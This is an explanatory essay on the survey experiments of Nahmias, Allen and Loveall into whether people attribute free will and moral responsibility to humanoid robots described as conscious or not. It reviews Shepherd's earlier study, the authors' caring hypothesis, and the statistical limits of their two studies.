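# "When Do Robots Have Free Will?": the survey experiments of Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall

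## Why ask people whether robots have free will

*When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall, is a work of experimental philosophy, the field in which researchers ask ordinary people philosophical questions and analyse their answers. All three authors were at Georgia State University. Their chapter is on pages 57 to 80 of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, an open-access volume edited by Bernard Feltz, Marcus Missal and Andrew Sims. Brill published the electronic edition in 2019, but the book is dated 2020.

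In two surveys, undergraduates read about future humanoid robots and rated what the robots were capable of. Students who read that the robots were conscious rated their free will slightly higher than students who read that they were not, and ratings of the robots' emotions statistically accounted for the difference. Students who read that the robots were conscious did not rate their moral responsibility higher.

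### The terms, and what a survey can show

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Free Will* gives the standard definition of free will as the kind of control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. Being morally responsible, in the sense central to the debate, means deserving praise or blame. The students' ratings are odd because one would expect judgements of free will and responsibility to move together.

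The word "consciousness" covers at least two things, which the philosopher Ned Block separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to feel the pain of a stubbed toe. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. For example, someone who remembers that the shop shuts at six can work out when to leave, walk faster, and warn a friend. The definition doesn't require the memory to feel like anything, or the person to be using it at the moment. Block says the information must be "poised" for use, a term Daniel Stoljar examines in *In Praise of Poise*. The two kinds of consciousness mostly occur together in people, but a story can give a robot one without the other.

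The surveys collect attributions, which are participants' judgements that a robot or a person has some capacity. Such judgements can't give a robot free will, even if everyone agrees. Philosophers still have two reasons to want the data. Many arguments about free will rely on intuitions that the philosopher takes to be widely shared, and surveys can check whether they are. Also, a theory of "free will" that has nothing to do with what people mean when they praise, blame and punish may be a theory of something else. Joshua Shepherd, whose experiment Nahmias and colleagues built on, gives both reasons and adds that popular opinion does not settle which theory is true, since arguments or evidence can outweigh an intuition. Nahmias and colleagues similarly hold that a theory should either fit the ordinary concept or explain why ordinary people get it wrong. They decline to defend any general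 view of how much weight intuitions deserve.

Ratings can show that people connect consciousness with free will, but researchers have to infer why, usually from which ratings rise and fall together.

### Shepherd's robot

The robot experiment is the last of three in Shepherd's *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (published online in 2014 and cited in the chapter by its 2015 journal date). The other two concern a man called Jim, who punches someone in a bar. In one, 144 participants read that Jim has no conscious control over his left hand. Some read that he threw the punch with that hand, and others that he used his right. Some also read that Jim loves fighting and has "KILL" tattooed on his fist, and others that he gives money to pacifist organisations. On a six-point scale, average ratings of Jim's free will stayed above 5 when he used his right hand and below 3 when he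 used his left, while his character made a much smaller difference.

When violent Jim punched with the uncontrolled hand, participants tended to deny that he did it of his own free will (2.91) but tended to hold him morally responsible (4.03). Shepherd suspected that a wish to blame an unpleasant man had influenced their answers. Whatever the cause, this gap between judgments of free will and judgments of responsibility is relevant to what Nahmias and colleagues later found.

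Jim's conscious control affects what causes the punch, so Shepherd used machines to test whether consciousness matters to people even when it makes no difference to behaviour. He recruited 179 adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. All read that humans had built humanoid machines with sophisticated computers instead of brains, which "look, talk, and act just like humans" and which only something like an x-ray could distinguish from humans. Some participants then read that the machines are conscious: they actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours, and "consciously deliberate about what to do". The rest read that the machines behave just like human beings but do none of these four things, and feel no pain even when they say "Ouch!"

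Then came the story. A machine named Sal is sitting in a coffee shop when a man gets up and leaves his wallet on the table. In one version Sal returns the wallet, and in the other Sal steals it. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, with statements that Sal acted of his own free will, was morally responsible, was in control of his behaviour, deserved blame (or praise), and decided to do what he did. (The paper prints the ends of this scale the wrong way round, with 6 as strong disagreement. The results make sense only if 6 meant strong agreement.)

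Participants gave the conscious Sal an average free will rating of 4.98 and the non-conscious Sal 2.97, on either side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of .34, meaning that whether Sal was described as conscious accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, after setting aside the effect of what he did with the wallet. What he did with the wallet had no detectable effect. Shepherd reports that answers on responsibility, control, blame and deciding closely tracked those on free will, but gives no figures for them, so the size of the effect on moral responsibility is unknown.

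Participants also said whether the description made sense to them. Of the 94 who answered about a non-conscious machine that behaves just like a human being, 68 accepted the description. Of the 83 who answered about a conscious machine, 76 did. Roughly a quarter of those who rated the non-conscious Sal therefore had some trouble with the premise, and it is hard to know what they were rating.

Shepherd concluded that most people tie free will and moral responsibility to consciousness, and not only because of how consciousness affects behaviour, since the two Sals behave identically. Philosophers must then either produce a substantive theory of the connection or justify dropping what looks like a central part of common sense.

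The wording is ambiguous, though. The non-conscious Sal lacks pain, emotion and colour experience, which are all cases of phenomenal consciousness, and he also does not "consciously deliberate". A participant could easily take this last phrase to mean that Sal doesn't deliberate at all and just runs through a routine without weighing anything. Someone who reads it that way may deny Sal free will because he doesn't reason, rather than because he doesn't feel. Shepherd acknowledges that the relation between deliberation and phenomenal consciousness is unclear, and suggests that people may find non-conscious deliberation hard to conceive of. The experiment varies all four things together, so it shows that the combination matters but can't show which of them affects people's judgments. Nahmias and colleagues set out to find which ones do.

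### A connection that few people explain

Like ordinary people, scientists and philosophers often link free will to consciousness. Daniel Wegner and other scientists who call free will an illusion cite experiments that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet ran in the 1980s to argue that unconscious brain processes start an action before any conscious decision can. Their argument assumes that a free action is one caused by a conscious will, and Nahmias and colleagues complain that people who assume this say little about why. The scientists' critics don't usually challenge the assumption either. Alfred Mele, who has spent years disputing what Libet's experiments show, grants that free will "would be in dire straits" if conscious decisions and intentions played no part in producing behaviour.

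Examples make it seem obvious that acting freely requires consciousness. A sleepwalker who eats the cake in the refrigerator does not seem to do so freely, and the lack of awareness seems to explain why. Philip Woodward opens *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action* with this case, then reports that there is no agreed general theory to explain it, because philosophers disagree about both what consciousness does and what freedom requires. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that the link is so intuitive that people tend not to notice it. Every agent people have met so far that seemed autonomous and responsible has also seemed conscious.

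Philosophers who explain why free will requires consciousness mostly appeal to some further ability. They argue, for example, that free will requires reasoning or self-control, and that human beings need consciousness for these. But this makes consciousness dispensable, because a creature that could reason just as well without it would be just as free. Several well-known theories seem to have this consequence, and some of them hardly mention consciousness.

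Neil Levy comes closest to requiring phenomenal consciousness. He holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. Someone who serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy, for example, would have to be aware of the allergy. But Levy means access consciousness, in which the fact has to be available to the person's reasoning. On Nahmias and colleagues' reading, it is irrelevant whether the person feels anything. Woodward points out that Levy's condition would require phenomenal consciousness after all if information counted as conscious only when it could also be experienced, but Levy does not hold that view.

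John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold people responsible for actions that come from a "reasons-responsive" mechanism, one that can recognise reasons for acting otherwise and, often enough, react to them. They add that people must take ownership of the mechanism, but don't say whether they must do so consciously. Gideon Yaffe sees no reason to suppose that responding to reasons requires consciousness. Daniel Dennett went further in 1984. He imagined non-conscious creatures that evaluate themselves rationally and react appropriately when someone gives them reasons, and asked: "Isn't that what freedom hinges upon, whether or not it amounts to consciousness?"

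The non-conscious Sal, if he really behaves just like a human being, would seem to meet all these conditions. Most of Shepherd's participants still denied him free will. Either they were mistaken or the theories leave something out.

Some philosophers give felt experience a more direct role in free will, but Nahmias and colleagues find their accounts unhelpful. Galen Strawson has suggested that a being without the experience of freedom would lack freedom itself. They object that if this experience has no effect on what the agent does, it is mysterious how it could make the agent free. Other philosophers appeal to a non-physical soul or to quantum mechanics, which they regard as explaining one mystery with another.

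### The caring hypothesis

Their own proposal is that the missing link is emotion. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. An agent has free will only if things can matter to that agent.
2. Things can matter only to a being that can feel how its choices turn out: pain, suffering or disappointment when they go badly, pleasure, joy or satisfaction when they go well.
3. To feel such things is to be phenomenally conscious.

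It follows that free will directly requires phenomenal consciousness, not as a human means to some other end. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall add that an agent probably also needs to foresee these feelings when weighing a choice. Moral decisions also require emotions such as guilt, shame, pride, regret and gratitude, because so much of what people care about involves other people.

The third step is close to a definition, and the first goes back to Harry Frankfurt. His early work located freedom in a person's attitude to their own desires. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it does not take it freely, because he is moved by a desire he would rather not be moved by. A machine might manage this kind of self-assessment without feeling anything. Frankfurt later made caring central. On this view, a free agent is guided by what he really cares about, and caring about something involves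 wanting to go on wanting it. Nahmias (2019), in *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?*, similarly says that an agent who cares has basic motives, which the agent holds for their own sake and which ground and guide all the others.

Chandra Sripada's *Self-expression* (2015) explains in detail what it is to care about something. In Sripada's example, a student called Katya wants to catch a bus to get to class, so that she can earn a medical degree and become a good doctor. The chain of reasons ends with something she simply cares about, relieving the suffering of people in need. Sripada defines such a "care" by what it does in a person's mind. The person wants the thing for its own sake. She wants to keep caring about it, and would feel some loss if a pill could take the care away. She tends to judge the thing good. Her emotions also depend on how it fares, so a man who cares about children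 displaced by war is anxious when they are threatened, glad when they are helped and sad when they are not. When all of this is true of someone, Sripada argues, it makes no sense to say that the thing doesn't matter to her.

The argument could fail at its second step. Sripada defines cares by their function, and a robot could have states with those functions. He describes anxiety, for example, as focusing attention on a threat and giving it priority over other matters. One can imagine a machine with a state that does this but feels like nothing, and ask whether the machine cares. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall concede that Sripada and others who write about caring never explicitly say that the emotions must be conscious, but suppose that these writers took it for granted. The three think that a being without feelings could have motives, and represent and evaluate them, but would lack the satisfaction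 and suffering that caring seems to consist in. This is their intuition, and they give no further argument to readers who don't share it. Later writers have questioned whether moral agency needs consciousness at all.

The paper's interest in social emotions comes from Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture published in 1962. Strawson tied responsibility to "reactive attitudes": the resentment people feel when someone shows them ill will, their gratitude for goodwill, and their guilt over their own bad conduct. To be responsible is to be a fitting target of such attitudes. Nahmias and colleagues take this to suggest that people hold a being responsible only if they see it as able to feel and express the relevant emotions itself. This goes beyond the basic idea, because the injured party feels the resentment, while the hypothesis concerns the feelings of whoever caused the injury.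 A natural way to connect the two would be to say that it is inappropriate to blame a being that can't feel guilt.

Strawson and Sripada were both writing about moral responsibility, so a hypothesis built from their work should predict that people will think a being that feels nothing lacks moral responsibility as well as free will.

Robots are a useful test case because a story can describe one that behaves just as a human does but feels nothing. If people say that such a robot has free will, then consciousness matters to them, at most, as the usual way humans come to reason and control themselves. If they say that it lacks free will, they seem to regard the capacity for experience as essential in itself. Humans can't serve as the test case, because people assume without thinking that other humans are conscious and free. Robots bring the opposite problem, since many people picture them as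 unfeeling and unfree before reading the story.

The hypothesis also leads to a prediction that Shepherd's experiment could not test. If caring is what matters, people should attribute little free will to a robot that experiences the smell of coffee or the sound of music but is never glad or sorry about anything. Their judgements about free will should follow their judgements about the robot's emotions much more closely than their judgements about its sensations. To test this, Nahmias and colleagues had to ask about emotion, sensation and reasoning separately.

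## Study 1: robots that behave exactly like humans

In their first study, Nahmias and colleagues described what the robots did without saying whether they were conscious, and left participants to judge what, if anything, the robots felt.

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall recruited 373 undergraduates at Georgia State University, who took the survey online. About two thirds were women, and the average age was just under 20. The researchers dropped 49 people who gave incomplete answers, missed attention checks or spent too little time on the survey, which left 324. They had randomly assigned each participant to read about robots that learn, preprogrammed robots or, in the control group, humans.

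### What the students read

Before answering, participants read a short text, or vignette, that began much like Shepherd's. It described future robots that nobody could tell from humans without something like an x-ray.

The next paragraph came in two versions. In the learning version, the robots learn from their interactions and change over time. Like humans, they pick up new languages by talking with people who speak them. In the preprogrammed version, the robots come with all the information they need to behave appropriately in any situation. Unlike humans, they can speak any language because someone programmed them to.

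Both robot groups then imagined observing several robots over a few weeks. Taylor gets a hand slammed in a car door, yells, and guards the hand until someone can fix it. Sam knocks a glass of water onto a woman called Gillian and apologises profusely. Kelly finds a dog whining with its paw trapped in a sewer grate, and frees the paw while petting the dog's head. Frances starts to shiver on a snowy evening walk and puts on a hat and gloves. Ryan stands in a supermarket aisle for a minute with a box of cereal in each hand, then puts one back. The control group imagined humans doing the same things.

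In a human, these scenes would suggest pain, remorse, sympathy, cold and indecision, but the text describes only behaviour. Nobody in them does anything worse than spill a drink, so the students rated blame and punishment in the abstract, whereas Shepherd's participants had a theft or a good deed to judge.

### The seven scales

Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the midpoint. The researchers asked them to answer according to their own understanding and not to guess what others would say. The researchers combined the answers into seven scales.

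| Scale | Statements | What the statements ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | 8 | Having free will, making choices, being able to do otherwise, controlling one's actions, actions being "up to them" |
| Moral responsibility | 5 | Being morally responsible, deserving blame for bad acts, punishment for illegal ones and reward for good ones |
| Basic emotions | 9 | Feeling happiness, frustration, anger, sadness, disappointment, awe, fear and disgust, and being able to suffer |
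| Strawsonian emotions | 9 | Feeling guilt, shame, pride, regret, embarrassment, admiration and indignation, and caring about what happens to oneself and to others |
| Conscious sensation | 4 | Experiencing, and not just processing, music, pictures, the smell of food and the feel of a soft blanket |
| Reason and reflection | 6 | Planning, deliberating, acting for reasons, having principles, evaluating one's own behaviour, imagining alternatives |
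| Theory of mind | 6 | Understanding others' emotions, empathising, predicting and explaining what others do, being aware of one's own thoughts |

Roughly a third of the statements were negative, and the researchers reversed the scores for these. This limits the influence of participants who agree with whatever they read. For each scale, the researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its statements correlate. By convention, values above .70 are acceptable. The values ranged from .73 for moral responsibility to .93 for basic emotions, so participants who thought the robots could feel one of these emotions tended to think they could feel the others too.

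The wording and grouping of the statements affect what the ratings can show. Only the sensation statements explicitly contrast experiencing something with merely processing it. A participant could agree with the emotion statements, which are about whether robots "can feel" fear or guilt, while thinking only of how the robots act. Caring is central to the paper's hypothesis but has no scale of its own, and the two statements about it are part of the Strawsonian scale, along with statements about emotions such as guilt and shame.

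### Robots compared with humans

Participants rated the robots lower than the humans on every scale, although both behaved in the same ways. Nahmias and colleagues report each difference as a t statistic, which depends on the number of participants as well as on the size of the difference. To recover the size, one can start from the formula for t:

t = (difference between the two averages) ÷ (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

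Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary within a group, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Multiplying t by the square root therefore gives the difference between the groups' mean ratings, measured in standard deviations.

The chapter doesn't give the group sizes, but the degrees of freedom printed with each t imply them. When two groups are compared, the degrees of freedom equal the total number of participants minus two. The comparisons between robots and humans have 322, which matches the sample of 324. A later comparison among only the participants who read about robots has 209. If all of them answered the question used in that comparison, 211 participants read about robots and 113 read about humans. The square root is then about 0.1166, and the gap for free will is 12.62 × 0.1166, or 1.47 standard deviations. The same calculation gives the other gaps.

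| Scale | t | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | 20.00 | 2.33 |
| Strawsonian emotions | 17.21 | 2.01 |
| Reason and reflection | 14.94 | 1.74 |
| Conscious sensation | 14.73 | 1.72 |
| Free will | 12.62 | 1.47 |
| Moral responsibility | 10.72 | 1.25 |
| Theory of mind | 10.28 | 1.20 |

These differences are very large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average free will rating for humans would be higher than about 93% of the ratings for robots. The ranking of the scales by size of difference is less informative, because scales whose statements are answered less consistently tend to show smaller differences, and moral responsibility and theory of mind had the two lowest alphas.

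The gap is widest for emotions, which fits the idea that people deny robots free will because robots don't feel, but the comparison can't establish that this is the reason. A test of the caring hypothesis requires people who accept that a robot reasons as well as a human and doubt only that it feels. These participants doubted the robots' reasoning about as much as their sensations, even after reading about Ryan and the cereal. Either doubt could explain their lower ratings of free will, and so could the fact that somebody built the robots. One statement on the free will scale is about whether the robots or their programmers are in control, and one on the responsibility scale is about which of them deserves blame. Both statements may lower the robots' scores for reasons unrelated to consciousness. The chapter prints only the robot wording, so it is unclear what the control group rated instead.

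The average ratings of the robots were near the midpoint. Nahmias and colleagues take this to mean that participants weren't very confident, which they find unsurprising given how little detail the vignette contains. An average of 4 could also come from a divided group, in which some people gave robots a 2 and others a 6. Either way, the ratings don't quite fit the researchers' remark that most people seem to picture robots as non-conscious and unfree. They show only that people attribute much less free will to robots than to humans.

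### Robots that learn and robots that don't

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall expected participants to attribute more to robots that learn than to preprogrammed ones. To their surprise, they found no detectable difference on any of the seven scales, either in this study or in Study 2, which used the same two paragraphs.

The chapter doesn't include the data behind this result, and the one statistic it gives seems to be a misprint. The phrase "all p-values < .10" appears for both studies, in the volume edited by Feltz and colleagues and in the authors' draft. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. If every p-value had been below .10, all the differences would have been significant or close to it, and it would make no sense to call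 the effect undetectable. The authors almost certainly meant "> .10".

On that reading, the observed differences were smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations, since each robot group had about 105 participants and the p-values were above .10. The true effect could be somewhat larger, so the study doesn't rule out a modest effect of learning. But learning is very unlikely to account for much of the gap between robots and humans.

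Nahmias and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have found this information less important than the rest of what they read about the robots. Or they may already picture robots as fully preprogrammed, and the few sentences in the learning version may not have been enough to change that. The survey included questions to check whether participants had taken in the description, but the chapter doesn't report the answers.

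A few sentences about whether a robot has a choice can change how people judge it. Horstmann and Krämer (2022), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 394 people take a quiz with a humanoid robot called Pepper, which commented on their performance. Participants believed the interaction was live, though they were watching pre-recorded videos. Some had read that Pepper freely decides what to say, and others that a programmer had specified its comments and it had no choice. Both groups rated Pepper's responsibility for its comments low on a scale from 1 to 5, but the first group's average was clearly higher (1.97, compared with 1.48).

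Unlike Horstmann and Krämer's text, the learning paragraph doesn't mention choice. A robot can learn a language without having any say in what it does, and its programmers might have designed the way it learns. This favours the authors' first explanation, that learning wasn't the information people cared about. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

### Splitting participants by their own answers

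Participants also answered yes or no to the statement "These robots have conscious experiences". Among those who had read about robots, the people who said yes gave higher ratings on all seven scales, including free will (t(209) = 5.97) and moral responsibility (t(209) = 4.72). The chapter doesn't report how many people gave each answer. These t values imply the smallest gaps if the split was even, so the gap was at least 0.82 standard deviations for free will and at least 0.65 for moral responsibility. For the other scales, the minimum ranges from 0.98 for basic emotions and sensation to 1.18 for Strawsonian emotions.

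Nahmias and colleagues note that the ratings became more polarised once they separated the two groups. The difference between the groups explains only a small part of why the averages were near the midpoint. The yes-or-no answer accounts for about 15% of the variation in free will ratings, so people who agreed about whether the robots were conscious still disagreed widely about whether they had free will.

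The split can't show that believing a robot to be conscious leads people to see it as free and responsible, because the participants sorted themselves into the two groups by their answers. Random assignment makes groups alike, on average, in everything except what the researchers vary. Without it, people who say that a robot is conscious may differ from people who say that it isn't in many other ways.

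Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate a closely related mistake with an imaginary civics class. Researchers assign students to the class at random, then compare voter turnout only among those who report little interest in politics afterwards. Students who are still uninterested after taking the class are unusually apathetic, so comparing them with uninterested students who never took it is unfair and could make the class appear to reduce voting. Montgomery and colleagues found that nearly half of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals had used information collected after the treatment in ways that could bias the results. They also warn against excluding participants based on their behaviour after the treatment. The 49 exclusions in Study 1 might be a case of this, but they are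 only 13% of the sample and could hardly produce gaps as large as those between robots and humans.

The difference in ratings between people who said yes and people who said no has several other possible explanations. Some people may rate robots higher on everything, perhaps because they readily see human qualities in machines. The results fit this well, since the people who said yes also gave the robots higher ratings for planning and for predicting what others will do.

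Believing that a robot is free could also lead people to believe that it is conscious. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested influence in both directions by randomly assigning participants to read different descriptions of Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant. Describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its capacity to sense and feel by about 30 points out of 100. Describing it as able to sense and feel raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. A student in Study 1 might therefore have decided that Ryan really chooses his cereal and inferred from this that he is conscious.

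The question about consciousness may also partly repeat the questions about free will. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, argue that in ordinary use "consciousness" mostly means being awake, aware and in control. The free will scale includes direct questions about control, so the two measures would overlap for participants who understood "conscious experiences" in this way, although the word "experiences" makes that reading less natural.

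In a footnote, Nahmias and colleagues concede that grouping people by their responses, without proper randomisation, risks misrepresenting the population they meant to study. They don't mention there the more serious problem that this split can't show what causes what. The researchers used the result mainly as a guide for designing Study 2, in which they randomly chose which participants would read that the robots were conscious.

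## Study 2: robots described as conscious or not conscious

For their second study, Nahmias and colleagues recruited another 474 undergraduates at Georgia State University. About 70% were women, and the average age was 20. The researchers randomly assigned the students to read either that the robots were conscious or that they were not. Because the groups no longer depended on participants' own opinions, as they had in Study 1, only the wording or chance could make them answer differently.

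The researchers combined the two descriptions with the learning and preprogrammed versions from Study 1, making four groups. This two-by-two design lets researchers estimate the effect of consciousness by averaging over the two kinds of programming, and the effect of programming by averaging over the two descriptions.

### The two descriptions

The text began as it had in Study 1 but left out the scenes with Taylor's hand and Ryan's cereal. Some students instead read that the robots behave just like human beings and also have "components that enable conscious experiences". These robots "actually feel pain, see colors, and experience emotions". The other students read that the robots have no conscious experiences. They process information so that they can do everything humans do, in the same ways, but only appear to feel pain, see colours and have emotions. Everyone then filled in the same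 seven scales.

The researchers also used a third description, which they left out of the analysis. It presented the robots' consciousness as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on anything they do. For example, a robot would feel pain, but the pain would play no part in making it cry out. In a footnote, the researchers say that they omitted this group for brevity, that its answers did not differ significantly from those of the conscious group, and that the idea was probably hard to get across. If the students had understood it, their answers would have shown whether people think consciousness has to affect what an agent does before it can make the agent free.

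The reported numbers of participants don't quite add up. The researchers say they removed 198 of the 474 recruits for being in the dropped condition, giving incomplete answers, missing attention checks or finishing too quickly. That would leave 276 people, but they report 278. The degrees of freedom in all the analyses fit 278, so the number of exclusions should probably be 196. If a third of the recruits read the dropped description, only about 38 people were removed for other reasons, which is 12% of the recruits in the other conditions and much the same as in Study 1.

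### Which ratings rose

The chapter reports each comparison as an F statistic, which sets the variation between groups against the variation within them. When a comparison involves only two groups, F is the square of t, so the conversion used for Study 1 needs only a square root:

gap in standard deviations = √F × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The chapter doesn't give the group sizes. If 139 students read each description, the gap in free will ratings was 0.24 standard deviations. This is the square root of F (√3.89 = 1.97) multiplied by √(1/139 + 1/139), which is 0.120. The gap was about 0.3 points on the 7-point scale.

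| Scale | F(1, 274) | Reported p | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious sensation | 22.03 | < .001 | 0.56 |
| Basic emotions | 13.73 | < .001 | 0.44 |
| Strawsonian emotions | 6.89 | < .01 | 0.31 |
| Free will | 3.89 | .05 | 0.24 |
| Theory of mind | 2.36 | > .05 | 0.18 |
| Moral responsibility | 0.80 | > .05 | 0.11 |
| Reason and reflection | 0.55 | > .05 | 0.09 |

Students who read that the robots were conscious gave higher ratings for sensations, both kinds of emotion and free will. The researchers found no significant difference on the other three scales. As before, learning made no detectable difference to any of the ratings, and the chapter doesn't report whether the effect of consciousness depended on learning.

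The free will result is barely significant. If the true effect were as large as the one observed, a repeat of the study with the same number of students would find a significant difference about half the time. The gap for theory of mind is three quarters as large, and the researchers count it as no discernible effect. The fact that one result was significant and the other was not is weak evidence that the two effects differ.

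The effect is also far smaller than the gap of at least 0.82 standard deviations between the self-sorted groups in Study 1. The self-sorting may explain much of the difference, but many students in Study 2 may also not have believed what they read. Students who believed the descriptions should have rated the robots' emotions near one end of the scale or the other, but the two groups' ratings of basic emotions differed by only 0.59 points out of a possible 6, and their ratings of sensation by 0.91. Since the descriptions changed students' views of the robots' feelings so little, they couldn't be expected to change views of the robots' freedom much.

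One of the null results supports the authors' argument. If people tied free will to consciousness only because they think consciousness makes reasoning possible, the conscious robots should have received higher ratings for reasoning, and there is no sign that they did. This evidence is limited because the students had read that both kinds of robot behave just like humans, and because a study of this size could miss a small effect.

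### Moral responsibility

The experiment did not find that people hold robots more responsible when they read that the robots are conscious. This is a problem for the caring hypothesis, which should predict that both ratings will rise. In Study 1, students who thought the robots were conscious rated them as more responsible by at least 0.65 standard deviations. When Study 2 randomly assigned people to read that the robots were or were not conscious, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations.

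Nahmias has suggested that ordinary people think free will and responsibility have different requirements. They may be willing to hold an intelligent robot responsible even if it isn't conscious, but more reluctant to say it has free will. If so, philosophers who define free will as the control that responsibility requires are using the phrase as a technical term, though perhaps a useful one. Shepherd found a similar gap in judgements of violent Jim, but Study 2 has no unpleasant character whom participants might simply have wanted to blame.

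The data are too imprecise to show that consciousness matters more for free will than for responsibility. If the conscious robots got the slightly higher responsibility ratings (the F statistic doesn't show the direction), the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.13 to 0.34 standard deviations. For free will it runs from just above zero to 0.47. The two ranges overlap so much that the true effects could be equal. To establish a difference, the researchers would have had to test the two effects against each other, and they report no such test.

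The questions may also have hidden an effect, since the students again rated blame in the abstract rather than for a particular action. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with stories about what a robot or a human did. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. Ratings of responsibility therefore depend partly on what the robot has done.

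Nahmias and colleagues acknowledge that their results on responsibility are inconsistent and call for more research. They still say that, if later studies confirm their findings, people consider emotions when judging whether agents are "free and responsible". Study 2 supports at most the claim about freedom.

### Why Shepherd found a much larger effect

In Shepherd's experiment, whether Sal was conscious accounted for about a third of the variation in free will ratings. The corresponding figure for Study 2 is 1.4%, calculated as F ÷ (F + 274).

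One possible reason is the wording. Nahmias and colleagues left Shepherd's ambiguous phrase about conscious deliberation out of both descriptions. Their study is therefore a cleaner test of whether feeling matters, because nothing in the text implies that the non-conscious robots don't weigh their options. If Shepherd's participants drew that conclusion about Sal, part of the effect he found was due to deliberation, and that part would disappear without the phrase.

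The two experiments also differ in other ways. Shepherd's participants read a reminder that Sal was "conscious" or "nonconscious" when the story introduced him, and they rated his free will with a single statement about what he had just done. The students in Study 2 rated robots in general on eight statements, including the one about programmers, which may have lowered the ratings of conscious robots.

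The participants also differed. Shepherd recruited adults online, while both later studies used only students at one American university, most of them about 20. Students may be more or less willing than other people to accept that a machine can feel. An experiment that added and removed the deliberation phrase, and changed nothing else, would show how much the phrase matters.

### Tracing the effect through emotions

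The free will ratings rose slightly, but that alone doesn't show that emotion was the reason, because the conscious robots could also see colours. To separate the effects of emotion and colour vision, the researchers used mediation analysis. *Causal mediation analysis* defines a mediator as a third variable on the causal path between a treatment and an outcome. For example, if a new bus route brings more patients to a clinic because it shortens their journey, journey time is the mediator.

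The researchers considered only the scales that the description had clearly affected: Strawsonian emotions, basic emotions and conscious sensation. The analysis had four steps.

1. They estimated the total effect of the description on free will ratings, which was .31 points.
2. They estimated its effect on each of the three possible mediators.
3. They estimated how well each mediator predicted free will ratings when the description and the other two mediators were held constant. For example, among students who had read the same description and agreed about basic emotions and sensation, a rating one point higher for Strawsonian emotions went with a free will rating .37 points higher.
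4. They checked how much of the description's effect remained once all three mediators were held constant. This remainder is the direct effect.

Multiplying the result of the second step by the result of the third gives the part of the effect that runs through each mediator.

| Mediator | Effect of the description on it | Its link with free will | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawsonian emotions | .40 | .37 | .148 |
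| Basic emotions | .59 | .19 | .112 |
| Conscious sensation | .91 | .04 | .036 |

The products add up to about .30, and adding the direct effect of only .0034 gives the total of .31, apart from rounding. Nearly half of the effect runs through Strawsonian emotions and over a third through basic emotions. Nahmias and colleagues call this full mediation, meaning that the emotion ratings account for the whole effect.

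The chapter's best evidence for the caring hypothesis is the contrast between emotion and sensation. Describing the robots as conscious raised sensation ratings more than any others, but those ratings had almost no link with free will ratings once emotion ratings were held constant, as the hypothesis predicts.

The contrast with sensation is clearer for Strawsonian emotions than for basic ones. The printed t values imply a 95% interval of about .01 to .37 for the link between basic emotions and free will, and about −.06 to .14 for sensation. These intervals overlap, so sensation could be linked to free will as strongly as basic emotions are. The way the scales divide feelings may also have weakened sensation's link. None of the sensation scale's four statements is about pain, which Nahmias, Allen and Loveall list among the feelings that make things matter to an agent, and the statement about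 suffering is on the basic emotions scale.

### Does the mediation analysis show what causes what?

The term "full mediation" is more definite than the results justify. The 95% interval for the direct effect runs from −.26 to .26. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from their own data and repeating the analysis on each. The study therefore can't rule out a direct effect of .26, which would be most of the total effect of .31. The chapter gives no intervals for the indirect effects (the products in the table), although the claim about emotion rests on them.

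A more basic difficulty is that the researchers randomly assigned the description each student read, but not what the student thought about the robots' emotions. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* points out that even in a randomised experiment, the link between a measured mediator and the outcome is only a correlation unless researchers run a further experiment that changes the mediator itself. As in Study 1, some students may have rated machines generously on everything, or students' beliefs about free will may have influenced their beliefs about emotion, rather than the reverse. Guilt and regret make most sense in someone who could have acted differently, so a student who thinks that robots choose freely has a reason to think that they can feel guilty.

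The tiny direct effect is some evidence against the first of these possibilities. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) shows that when a treatment has no remaining association with the outcome after researchers control for the mediators, this is evidence both that the treatment has no direct effect and that no hidden factor is distorting the link between mediators and outcome. Suppose that emotion ratings have no influence on free will ratings, and that the two go together only because some students give machines high ratings on both. Controlling for emotion would then subtract an arbitrary amount from the effect of the description, and the remainder would be zero only by coincidence. In Study 2 the remainder was almost zero, but the interval is so wide that the true remainder could be some way from zero, which would take less of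 a coincidence.

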